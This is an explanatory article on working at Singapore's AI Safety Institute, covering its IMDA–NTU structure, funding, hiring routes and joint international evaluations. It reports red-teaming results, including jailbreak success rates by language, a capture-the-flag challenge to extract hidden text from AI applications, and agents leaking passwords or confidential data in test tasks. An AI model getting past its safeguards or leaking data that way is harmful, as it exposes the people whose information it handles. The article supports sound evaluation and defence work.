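# Singapore's AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University as a Career Route

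## What the institute is and who runs it

The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) is the country's state-backed body for testing AI models and researching their safety. Two organisations run it together. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is a statutory board, which is a public agency with its own staff under a government ministry. The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) is a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). Anyone who wants to work at the institute has to find out which of the two is hiring, because the jobs differ a good deal.

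Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Their main activity is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, work on standards and cooperate with other governments.

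Singapore got its institute by giving an existing research centre a second job.

### How a digital trust centre became a safety institute

Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the DTC at a technology conference on 1 June 2022. According to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), the centre would lead research and development in "trust technologies" and train people in them. The main example was privacy-enhancing technology, which lets organisations analyse data without exposing it. Trust technologies also included tools for checking and explaining the performance of AI systems, but the announcement came six months before ChatGPT's release, and the centre was not proposed as a place to test chatbots.

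The Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million grant, from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, started on 1 October 2022. The centre's executive director dates its launch to 1 November 2022, but IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes it as "launched" in June. Most likely, the minister unveiled the centre in June and it began work in the autumn.

On 22 May 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designated the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) as Singapore's AI safety institute. The university announced this in a one-sentence notice, Digital Trust Centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). That month, governments at a summit in Seoul launched an international network of such institutes, and Singapore now had one that could represent it.

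In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues wrote that Singapore had repurposed an existing body to focus more on safety and evaluations, but that too little information was public to judge whether it had come to resemble the British, American and Japanese institutes. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank comparison from the same year, was more positive about repurposing an existing body. It said that this can mean more bureaucracy, but pointed out that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, or deliberately attacked a leading model to find its failures. It also warned that the DTC has a wider scope than most of its counterparts and must balance safety against goals such as innovation and AI adoption.

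Governments commonly reuse older bodies to govern AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that matter in AI policy but have no frontier developer of their own. Four in five of the governance bodies it mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Singapore's institute lacks that power too. Of the institutes CFG compared, only the European Union's AI Office had regulatory powers. Staff at the Singapore AISI can publish a bad result or take it to a ministry or a developer, but they cannot keep a model off the market.

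### The split between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre

Official descriptions differ on whether the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) is the institute or contains it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls the DTC "the designated Singapore AISI", working in partnership with IMDA. The DTC says it "also houses" the institute. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026) lists the two side by side, with trust technologies as the DTC's field and AI safety policy and technical work as the institute's. Outside analysts also differ on where the institute sits. CFG put it under IMDA, while *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, placed it in the university.

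The division of work is clearer than the formal structure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists IMDA on its website as the overall agency. IMDA develops baseline policy and handles relations with foreign governments and their safety institutes. The DTC leads national research and development in its field and brings in researchers from other universities. The two organisations lead the technical work together.

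Singapore's international agreements follow this pattern. In the partnership with Britain, IMDA and the British technology department are the responsible agencies, while the DTC and Britain's institute take part as the designated safety institutes, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. Dealings with companies also go through government. IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft that covers joint research into AI agents and new evaluation methods, and TechNode Global reported that the Singapore AISI would join the two in exploring a framework for trusted access to frontier models. In October 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information itself signed a memorandum with the AI developer Anthropic. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, reported that the company promised technical exchanges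 on evaluating its models, although its head of Asia-Pacific policy said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased ones. A researcher at NTU may work on projects that come out of such deals, but government officials negotiate them.

Both IMDA and the university do technical work, and IMDA also does policy. Engineers in IMDA's BizTech Group built Moonshot, the open-source tool the Singapore AISI uses to test models. Ong Chen Hui, the assistant chief executive in charge of that division, oversees IMDA's work on AI safety, quantum communications and green computing. She also launched the DTC, according to SICW's *Dr Ong Chen Hui*, a speaker biography from Singapore's annual cybersecurity conference. Policy has a separate head, Lee Wan Sie, who was IMDA's cluster director for AI governance and safety as of April 2025, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Wan Sie LEE* (2025).

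IMDA also helps direct the DTC. The Digital Trust Centre's *Our People* lists IMDA's chief executive and an NTU vice-president as co-chairs of a fifteen-member committee. The other members include people from the defence ministry, the national cybersecurity agency, the state investor Temasek and Google Cloud. The list uses the digital ministry's old name, so some of these people have probably left.

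The split gives applicants two possible employers. A post at IMDA is a government job that produces tools and policy. IMDA's *From Labs to Policy* (2025) advertises the career of Seok Min, a technical research lead in the BizTech Group who came from applied AI in the private sector. Her team built the first prototype of Moonshot within weeks, with help from an intern and IMDA's product managers and software engineers. She also presents the agency's work at events such as Black Hat Asia, a security conference. Her job is engineering with some public-affairs work, and IMDA's account barely mentions academic publication.

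A post at the DTC is a university job. NTU's advertisement *Research Fellow Trust Technologies* is for a fixed-term research post with NTU as the employer. The work is the kind of research and development that leads to papers and prototypes. Three of the nine topics listed concern AI models directly: AI assurance, adversarial machine learning (attacks that make a model fail) and assessing whether a model is trustworthy. The others are mostly about privacy and secure computing, so someone could hold this job at Singapore's AI safety institute without ever evaluating a language model.

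### What the institute works on

When IMDA designated the DTC, it gave the institute four initial areas of interest. As IMDA explains them, they are:

- testing and evaluation, which means methods for testing AI models
- safe model design, development and deployment, covering practices over the whole life of a model
- content assurance, which deals with risks from AI-generated content
- governance and policy, where research feeds into the rules and frameworks that government writes.

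This broad list includes work for people who want to change how models are trained, people who watermark images, and lawyers.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute now describes a narrower programme with two lines of research, technical testing and societal impact studies, alongside its international partnerships. One branch of the technical testing checks whether models stay safe and reliable across languages and cultures, and the other examines AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. The societal studies look at how AI affects people and institutions. The institute gives emotional dependency and "cognitive offloading", the habit of handing one's thinking over to a machine, as examples.

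Lam Kwok Yan, the executive director, explained the focus on language and culture in an interview with IMDA. He argued that a model which behaves as specified can still be unsafe if it ignores the norms of the society that uses it. His example was a request to criticise the monarchy, which is ordinary in one country and offensive in another. He recommends that testers check whether a model's answers are culturally acceptable in a language they know well before they test other languages, because they can misread the errors if they do both at once. He also wants a taxonomy of AI risks with a rigorous test for each type, because he thinks no single method will fit them all.

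This is a wider idea of safety than the one behind the first institutes. The Digital Trust Centre's definition covers malfunctions in traditional AI systems as well as harmful or misleading output from generative models. Neither the four initial areas nor the current programme includes chemical and biological misuse, which Araujo and colleagues gave as typical targets of a safety institute's evaluations. The British and American institutes were a closer match for a researcher worried mainly about catastrophic misuse. Singapore's programme is the better fit for someone who speaks Thai, Tagalog or Bahasa Indonesia and wants to know whether a model's safeguards work in that language, a question few institutes have made so central to their work.

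The institute's summary of its present work no longer mentions safe model design, but the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) still covers it. The DTC's listed research topics include "machine unlearning" (removing something a model has learned), the use of language models to attack other language models, and watermarks that trace harmful content to its source. The DTC also names six projects as relevant to the institute: three at NTU, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. They include work on hallucination, biased and toxic output from image generators, and fairness testing. Another is on verifiable computation, a branch of cryptography that lets a user confirm a result without redoing the calculation. The DTC files it under "Enhance LLM", though it fits that category poorly. The project seems to have suited the centre's older mission and been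 labelled as safety work afterwards.

### How much of the centre is about AI safety

"Trust technologies" is IMDA's term for tools that strengthen a digital system's privacy, accountability, identity, integrity, fairness, safety or compliance, according to a footnote in the conference version of IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*. The Digital Trust Centre divides the field into four research areas:

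| Research area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Trusted analysis | Drawing conclusions from sensitive data while keeping the data private |
| Trusted accreditation | Evaluating whether digital products and services deserve trust, including the fairness of AI |
| Trusted compute | Secure computation across distributed systems |
| Trusted identity | Verifying digital identities and assets |

AI evaluation falls under accreditation. The rest of the centre's work is mainly on privacy, security and identity, as are its featured industry partnerships. Mastercard's joint laboratory with NTU works on cybersecurity and digital trust. Ant International, a payments company, runs a joint laboratory with the university that develops privacy tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a fact without revealing the data behind it.

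The director's career has the same slant. Lam is a cybersecurity researcher who earned his doctorate at Cambridge in 1990 and founded a security company, PrivyLink, in 1997. He heads both the DTC and the Singapore AISI, and from 2018 to 2025 he also directed NTU's centre for privacy-preserving technologies, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025). His co-director at the DTC, Wang Huaxiong, is a mathematician who was deputy director of that privacy centre.

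Neither IMDA nor the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) publishes a headcount for the institute. The nearest substitute is the DTC's staff directory, which lists 30 people below the level of the directors and affiliated professors, with each person's interests or duties. Seven list AI safety or AI security. Seventeen list privacy, digital identity, or blockchain and decentralised finance, including two who also list AI safety or security. Six have operational duties such as grants administration, design or partnerships, and the remaining two work on other kinds of machine learning.

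Seven is a rough figure because staff choose their own keywords, directories go out of date, and an engineer listed under "large language models" may well work on safety tests. It also excludes IMDA's staff, including those who built Moonshot. Still, it suggests a small group inside a centre that mostly does other things. In late 2024, when Singapore was still hiring and setting its priorities, CSIS found that the more established institutes employed about 20 to 30 people, most of them technical specialists.

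Four of the seven are research fellows, a grade that normally requires a doctorate, and three are research engineers. Their subjects include red-teaming, the security of AI agents, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Interpretability isn't on any of the official lists of priorities, so researchers evidently have some freedom to choose their own topics.

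## The testing work and the international ties

The Singapore AISI does much of its published testing jointly with other countries' institutes, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* dates the Network's start to November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when members confirmed the new name in San Diego and the UK became the coordinator.

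The Network has dropped the word "safety" from its name, but that changes little for Singapore, which has mostly contributed work on how to test models well. Singapore is also the only Southeast Asian member, which influences the choice of languages the Network tests.

### How a joint test works

The Network's second joint testing exercise, which Singapore led, examined whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

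1. The team chose 699 English prompts from three public datasets. They covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Some of the prompts were harmless.
2. The institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 new prompts.
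3. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different set-ups.
4. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. Staff at the institutes then graded the answers themselves, using a guide that Singapore wrote.
5. The team compared the two sets of grades. Where they differed, the human grade counted and the annotator wrote down the reason.

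The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

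The model judge was less reliable than it appears from the headline figures. It disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages (Malay was not one of them), and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then helped with the harmful request anyway. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The tested model explained what condition the hair must be in and recommended a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it.

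Some problems remained even when the translation was good. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, then graded the answers by Canadian law. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so there was no violation to test. Noticing such problems takes knowledge of the place as well as the language.

The results come from a single run per language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese were consistent. Most languages had few annotators, and the models are old. Google has since released Gemma 3, for example. The figures are weak evidence about the chatbots people use at the end of 2026, but the procedure could be repeated on any of them.

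### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain led a strand on cybersecurity and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's strand had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Each agent could call simulated tools, such as a file reader, and the graders looked at its whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer.

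Some tasks were openly malicious, and the right response was to refuse. Others were ordinary requests with a trap in them, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

This was harder to translate than a list of questions, because the institutes also had to translate 132 tools per language. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool fails. Some of these errors got through.

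Both models had low pass rates. The larger, closed model passed about 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight one passed about 14 to 35%. The pass rate measures competence as well as safety, so a failed task does not necessarily mean that the agent did harm. An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in some failure of execution.

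English was slightly ahead overall, at around 40%, but only because of the larger model. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. With 156 tasks and a single run, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

Human graders and the two model judges disagreed more often than in the chatbot exercise. Depending on the language, the disagreement rate was 15 to 36% for one judge and 23 to 41% for the other, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin. Newer models may judge better, but an institute would need human graders in each language to find out.

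### The missing Southeast Asian languages

Malay was the only Southeast Asian language in the second exercise. The third had none and covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Neither exercise included Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese or Filipino.

The Network's choice of languages depends on its membership because members supply the fluent speakers. Kenya contributed Kiswahili and wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines are not members, so it is left to Singapore to advocate for their languages.

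The exercises did not measure whether an agent will leak a password or help with a fraud when instructed in Thai or Vietnamese. Results from other languages are a poor substitute because no consistent pattern emerged. For Malay, there are figures for chatbots but not for agents.

A speaker of one of these languages could help fill the gap by rewriting tasks for local names and laws, adapting the tools, grading the answers and checking the model judge. Whether anyone can do this work inside the Network probably depends on Singapore, since no other member has as strong a reason to add these languages.

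### The data leakage study with South Korea

The Singapore AISI dealt with several of these weaknesses in a smaller study with South Korea's institute. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. Each institute designed six tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, processing a refund or booking a flight. In one, an assistant has to arrange a meeting between two companies and send everyone a summary of their previous meeting. The notes from that meeting mention that one company may sue the other, which the assistant should tell only the staff of the company considering the lawsuit.

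The researchers scored correctness and safety separately, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. They also recorded how often an agent never reached the risky step, because such an agent had no chance to leak data. Each institute built its own test environment and ran all twelve tasks ten times on each of three models. A fourth model graded the runs, and people reviewed a 10% sample.

Depending on the model and which of the two sets of tasks it was given, between 17% and 58% of runs in Singapore's environment were both fully correct and fully safe, compared with between 15% and 35% in Korea's. Scores on individual criteria were much higher, at 74 to 94% for correctness and 80 to 100% for safety, so most failed runs had only a few slips. In a task about a delayed delivery, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in all of Singapore's runs but broke at least one data-handling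 rule in each run.

On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35% in Korea's, although the model, tasks and scoring criteria were the same. Part of any such score evidently comes from the tester's software, so comparisons between institutes need to allow for that.

### The Red Teaming Challenge and who can enter

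IMDA's Red Teaming Challenge covers the region's languages. In the first edition, on 5 November 2024, experts from nine Asian countries tested four language models for stereotypes about social groups. There was also an online part, but sign-up has closed, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*.

The second edition took place in Singapore from 19 to 21 January 2026. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), it brought together more than 80 participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. In a three-hour "capture the flag" exercise, they tried to get simulated AI applications to reveal hidden text. There were seven applications in English and the same seven in a regional language. Each ran on either Google's Gemma 3 or a version of SEA-LION, a model developed by AI Singapore, a national AI programme.

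IMDA sorted the attacks into four categories and worked out how many attempts succeeded:

| Attack category | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 59% |
| Second | 22% | 53% |
| Third | 38% | 26% |
| Fourth | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concluded that applications in regional languages were more vulnerable to most kinds of attack. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) went further and called the English versions "far more secure". The figures support that only for the second category. The gap was moderate in the first category and almost zero in the fourth, and the English versions did worse in the third. The regional figures are averages over all 14 countries, so they cannot show whether applications are safer in Thai than in Khmer.

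Entry to the 2026 event was by invitation. Each country had a partner institute, which nominated five people fluent in English and the regional language. The nominees didn't all have to be engineers: some worked in AI or cybersecurity, and others were academics in fields such as linguistics and sociology. These were the Southeast Asian partners:

| Country | Nominating institute | Language tested besides English |
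|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Authority for Info-communications Technology Industry | Malay |
| Cambodia | Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology | Khmer |
| Indonesia | Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional, the national research agency | Indonesian |
| Laos | Ministry of Technology and Communications | Lao |
| Malaysia | Universiti Sains Malaysia | Malay |
| Myanmar | University of Computer Studies, Yangon | Burmese |
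| Philippines | Education Center for AI Research | Filipino |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | Malay |
| Thailand | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Thai |
| Vietnam | Hanoi University of Science and Technology | Vietnamese |

Someone in Penang or Hanoi who wants to take part in a future edition should therefore start with the institute in their own country, though IMDA may change the partners or the rules.

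Participants were trained in how AI applications work and where they fail, and practised on a public red-teaming game. High scorers won token prizes, and participants were named in the published report. Officials from the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance and representatives of the Network observed, so participants could meet people who do this work for governments. IMDA mentions related in-person workshops during the visit but doesn't say what they taught or whether anyone else could attend. On the published evidence, the workshops were an extra for people who already had an invitation, which makes them a poor basis for planning a career step.

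### Research priorities and guidance for companies

Singapore also hosts meetings that set research priorities. In 2025 more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met there and agreed on a list of technical problems, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. A short summary beside Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* describes the Consensus as a "living document" open to comments from researchers.

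A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition. It covers the growth of misuse and incidents over the past year, and a companion report covers managing the risks of autonomous agents, according to Singapore AISI's web page for the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). The Consensus is a research agenda and offers no jobs, but applicants can use it to see which problems the institute's hosts and their guests consider urgent.

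The testing work contributes more directly to guidance. On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched a starter kit for companies that want to test AI agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that it covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, the decisions it makes along the way, and whether it stays within its permissions. The Korean study offered a similar lesson, since correct results often came from careless steps. IMDA consulted the Singapore AISI, other government agencies and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Singtel. It also named the first accredited testing firms on the day of the launch.

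The Singapore AISI adapted an earlier starter kit, for applications built on language models, for a 2026 article on how to test whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists that article among the Network members' contributions around a meeting in Seoul, where the Network also presented its first guidance for outside evaluators. The members plan to work next on agents, an area where Singapore has more experience than most.

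### What the company agreements give the institute

Good testing methods are of limited use without access to the newest models. IMDA's memorandum with Microsoft, signed on 12 June 2026, includes work on testing how safely models operate in different languages. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, notes that Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is not a leading developer of frontier models. But it has its own models and offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. Microsoft has similar agreements with the British and American institutes.

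Google's partnership with Singapore's digital ministry, expanded in May 2026, also includes AI safety as a subject (Mitchell, 2026, *Google expands Singapore AI pact across public sector*).

Anthropic's agreement with the ministry dates from 14 October 2026. It covers model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). At the launch, co-founder Ben Mann said that work with safety institutes helps the company understand what a new model can do, Koh reported. Singapore still gets no priority access to unreleased models, though organisations there, like those elsewhere, can apply to the company's cyberverification programme.

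This falls short of what IMDA would like. In June it argued that early access lets trusted partners strengthen their defences before attackers can use a model. Access also depends on the US government. In July 2026 a member of parliament asked how Singapore would secure access to frontier models after a US order barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. The ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that access is helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research. Anyone who wants to join the institute mainly to examine unreleased models should ask which ones, if any, it can currently test.

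### Whether a university post leads into this work

IMDA and NTU share the institute's technical work, so a research fellow at the Digital Trust Centre might expect to join these exercises. The published author lists don't show whether fellows take part. The reports on the second and third exercises list contributors without their employers, and the Korean study gives its four Singaporean authors' affiliation only as "Singapore AI Safety Institute".

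The contributor lists suggest a small, stable team. Both exercise reports seem to group contributors by country, starting with a dozen from Singapore, and nine of those names appear in both. At least two of the dozen in the second exercise are IMDA staff: Lee Wan Sie, its head of AI policy, and Darshini Ramiah, a senior manager in AI governance and safety. Lee also contributed to the third exercise. Ramiah co-organised the 2026 Red Teaming Challenge, and the two IMDA colleagues who discussed it with GovInsider are also managers in AI governance and safety.

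IMDA therefore looks like the surer way into joint testing, although some of the other contributors may well work at NTU. An applicant for a university post should ask the supervisor whether anyone in the group has worked on a joint exercise and whether the post includes time for the next one.

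## How the money reaches researchers

The Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million grant dates from nearly three years before IMDA designated the centre as the AI safety institute. In July 2021 The Edge Markets reported that IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the government body that administers Singapore's research plans, would put the money into "digital trust capabilities" over five years.

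The grant therefore has to cover all trust technologies. It also has to pay for research grants to other institutions, engineers who help companies build products, secure computing environments for trials, international exchanges and training. The DTC has not published how much goes to each activity or to AI safety.

### When the grant runs out

In his message for the Digital Trust Centre, Lam describes the grant as an investment "over the next five years". Counted from the grant's start on 1 October 2022, those five years end in September 2027. Anyone starting a two-year contract at the centre in early 2027 has reason to ask which budget will pay for the second year.

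The money came from the national research plan for 2021 to 2025, according to the National Research Foundation's *Smart Nation and Digital Economy*. The next plan, the Singapore Government's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*, covers 2026 to 2030 and has a budget of S$37 billion. About S$1.2 billion of that is for the digital domain, which includes AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity. The new plan gives the DTC a role as a common platform for developing and testing technologies for safe and trustworthy AI, so the government evidently expects the centre to continue. However, the plan attaches no sum to that role and mentions no extension of the old grant. There is also no public figure for a separate institute budget.

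Larger sums are going into AI research generally. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) covers 2025 to 2030 and lists "responsible AI" among its priorities. Part of the money comes from the older research plan, according to JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, so not all of it is additional to the new one. Some of it will fund new AI Research Centres of Excellence. Teo (2026), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, said public research institutions would host these centres, with teams of established and younger researchers working on long-term questions. She did not mention the DTC or the Singapore AISI. A centre for responsible AI could employ more safety researchers than the institute does, and it could be at another university.

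The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) also leads a newer programme on safe AI in building and construction, which funds the centre's current doctoral scholarships, according to its *Research Scholarship at DTC*. The themes are low-carbon buildings, prefabricated construction and AI agents for construction work. Applicants who hope to evaluate language models should read the project description closely before applying.

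### The two grant calls

The DTC has passed some of its money on to researchers through two competitive calls, both now closed.

| | Research call | Innovation call |
|---|---|---|
| Open for proposals | 30 June to 30 August 2023 | 17 June to 19 August 2024 |
| Planned start of projects | December 2023 onwards | Mid-February 2025 onwards |
| Maximum grant | S$2 million | S$1 million |
| Length | Up to three years | 12 months |
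| Company partner | Encouraged | Required |

Both maximums include 30% for indirect costs, which are the overheads of the host institution, such as space and administration.

The Digital Trust Centre's *Research Grant Call* covered all four of the centre's research areas. Under accreditation, the centre asked for scientific methods of testing models for fairness, explainability, robustness and hallucination. Applicants had to show that their idea was novel, fitted the centre's objectives, had a possible use in industry, would benefit digital trust and was relevant to Singapore. The listed topics did not include dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. The list was open-ended, but a proposal on that subject would have been hard to get funded.

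The second call opened less than four weeks after IMDA designated the institute, and its scope had moved towards AI safety. The Digital Trust Centre's *Innovation Grant Call* has a "Safe AI" heading, which it links to frontier models, harm to society and public safety. Topics under that heading include harmful content, value alignment (getting a model to act on the values people intend) and disinformation.

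The terms were less suited to basic research on those topics. Each team needed a company with a presence in Singapore, and the company had to contribute staff. It could also contribute cash, and the amount affected who would own the resulting intellectual property. The grant money went only to the university or research institute. Proposals had to start from a specific real-life use case, and the DTC would not fund doctoral scholarships. These terms would have suited a project to test a bank's chatbot for false answers, but not a doctoral student's open-ended work on alignment.

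Timing is now a problem for job seekers. A three-year research project that started in December 2023 is due to end in December 2026, and an innovation project that began on schedule finished early that year. Some projects may have started late or been extended, but the DTC does not appear to have announced a third call. New posts at the centre will probably depend on the rest of the core grant or on newer programmes such as the one on construction.

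### Who can receive a grant

Only universities and research institutes based in Singapore could apply to either call. IMDA says the innovation call was open to all of them, so its funding was not reserved for NTU.

The DTC's detailed terms are probably similar to AI Singapore's, since the National Research Foundation supports both. For its 2022 research call, AI Singapore (2024) required lead investigators and co-investigators to hold a full-time post at a Singaporean institution, which it defined as at least nine months' service a year based in the country or a 75% appointment. It funded only research done in Singapore. Other researchers could join as collaborators, but they received none of the money.

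A researcher elsewhere in Southeast Asia can therefore benefit by collaborating with the institute or by being hired there. Collaboration may bring a joint paper and a useful contact, but someone other than the institute has to pay the collaborator's salary.

Most of the opportunity is in being hired onto a project, because these grants are largely for staff. AI Singapore's grant-management rules (2020) allow a grant to pay the researchers whom investigators recruit, but not the investigators' own salaries. The grant may also cover a recruit's employment pass and relocation if the university's policies provide for them. It may pay student interns from abroad who hold no scholarship or other award, so an undergraduate in Vietnam could in principle be paid to spend a summer on such a project. Travel costs and honoraria for visiting researchers are also allowed.

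Foreign applicants face one disadvantage. In its 2022 call, AI Singapore told investigators and their institutions to make "reasonable efforts" to employ Singapore citizens and permanent residents. This is weaker than a quota, but it could count against a foreigner when a local candidate is about as good.

### What a S$2 million grant pays for

The DTC's call page gives the 30% for indirect costs without explaining what it is 30% of. In another Singaporean public grant, IAL's *Harmonized Grant Agreement*, from the Institute for Adult Learning, the limit is 30% of eligible direct costs. If the DTC uses the same method, the largest research grant works out like this:

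- direct costs: S$2 million ÷ 1.3 = about S$1.54 million
- indirect costs: 30% of that, or about S$460,000
- direct costs per year over three years: about S$513,000.

If the DTC instead takes 30% off the total, S$1.4 million is left for the research, or about S$467,000 a year.

Suppose a research fellow costs S$100,000 a year including benefits, a round number for illustration, not a published rate. The whole S$513,000 would then pay for five fellows. But a project that tests AI models also needs computing time, equipment and travel. If those take 30%, about S$359,000 is left, enough for three or four fellows.

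Some of that may go to doctoral students instead. Under AI Singapore's rules, scholarships carry no indirect costs, so S$100,000 of stipends and fees uses up only that amount of the grant, while S$100,000 of salaries uses up S$130,000. This gives a professor with a fixed grant a small financial reason to take on a student.

The innovation grant provides more money per year but lasts only 12 months. Its S$1 million leaves about S$769,000 for direct costs, enough to pay five fellows on the same assumptions.

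### The groups with relevant projects

The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists six projects as relevant to its work, and this list is the best public guide to which institutions the centre has supported in working on these subjects.

| Institution | Subject | Relevance, according to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| NTU | Making generative AI more robust and reducing hallucination | Preventing harmful output |
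| NTU | Unfair or toxic output from diffusion models, which generate images | Red-teaming |
| NTU | Verifiable computation | Enhancing language models |
| A*STAR | Testing for unfairness, repairing it and transferring the repair | Red-teaming |
| A*STAR | Checking whether systems trained by reinforcement learning can be trusted | Disinformation and hallucination |
| NUS | Evaluating explainable AI at scale | Enhancing language models |

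The A*STAR project on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, may be more relevant to someone interested in agents than its label suggests. The NUS project is the natural starting point for a researcher who wants to know whether explanations of a model's behaviour are any good.

The institute does not name the investigators, the amount or the funding call for any of the projects. It lists no company partners, so the 2023 research call is the more likely source. If each of the six projects received the full S$2 million, the total was S$12 million, just under a quarter of the DTC's grant, and would have paid for about 20 fellows on the assumptions above. The true number of fellows is probably lower, since S$2 million was the most a project could receive and some of the money may have gone to students.

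An applicant can find the people involved by searching for recent papers on the project subjects and reading the acknowledgements. AI Singapore requires its grant holders to name the National Research Foundation and their award number in that section, and researchers with DTC money probably have to do something similar. A professor whose project is ending may still know who has the next grant.

### Calls from other funders

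Projects funded through AI Singapore's most recent call on AI safety should last longer. According to the *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025*, a team could receive up to S$1.2 million over up to three years, with up to S$900,000 for technical AI researchers and up to S$300,000 for colleagues in the social sciences, humanities or arts. Again, only institutions in Singapore could apply, and the amounts included 30% for indirect costs.

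The four themes were "Control of Agents", social resilience, discrimination and copyright. "Control of Agents" covered alignment and safety, communication, and evaluation and trust. Social resilience included how AI affects people's skills and relationships, which is close to the Singapore AISI's own studies of emotional dependency and cognitive offloading. This theme gives psychologists and sociologists a route into the work.

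Projects were due to start on 1 January 2026, so they could run until the end of 2028. For a researcher seeking a post on agent safety in 2027, these teams are worth checking before the DTC's older projects. The teams will be small, because the technical share leaves about S$231,000 a year after indirect costs, enough for two fellows and a little computing.

AI Singapore's 2022 research call funded bigger projects, at up to S$5 million over five years. One of its four themes was machine unlearning, specifically removing a person's data from a trained model and proving that it is gone. Another was detecting misinformation and deepfakes. A new call does not produce jobs quickly. Proposals for this one closed in March 2023, and AI Singapore announced the awards almost eleven months later. Work was due to begin in April 2024, so some of these grants could last until 2029.

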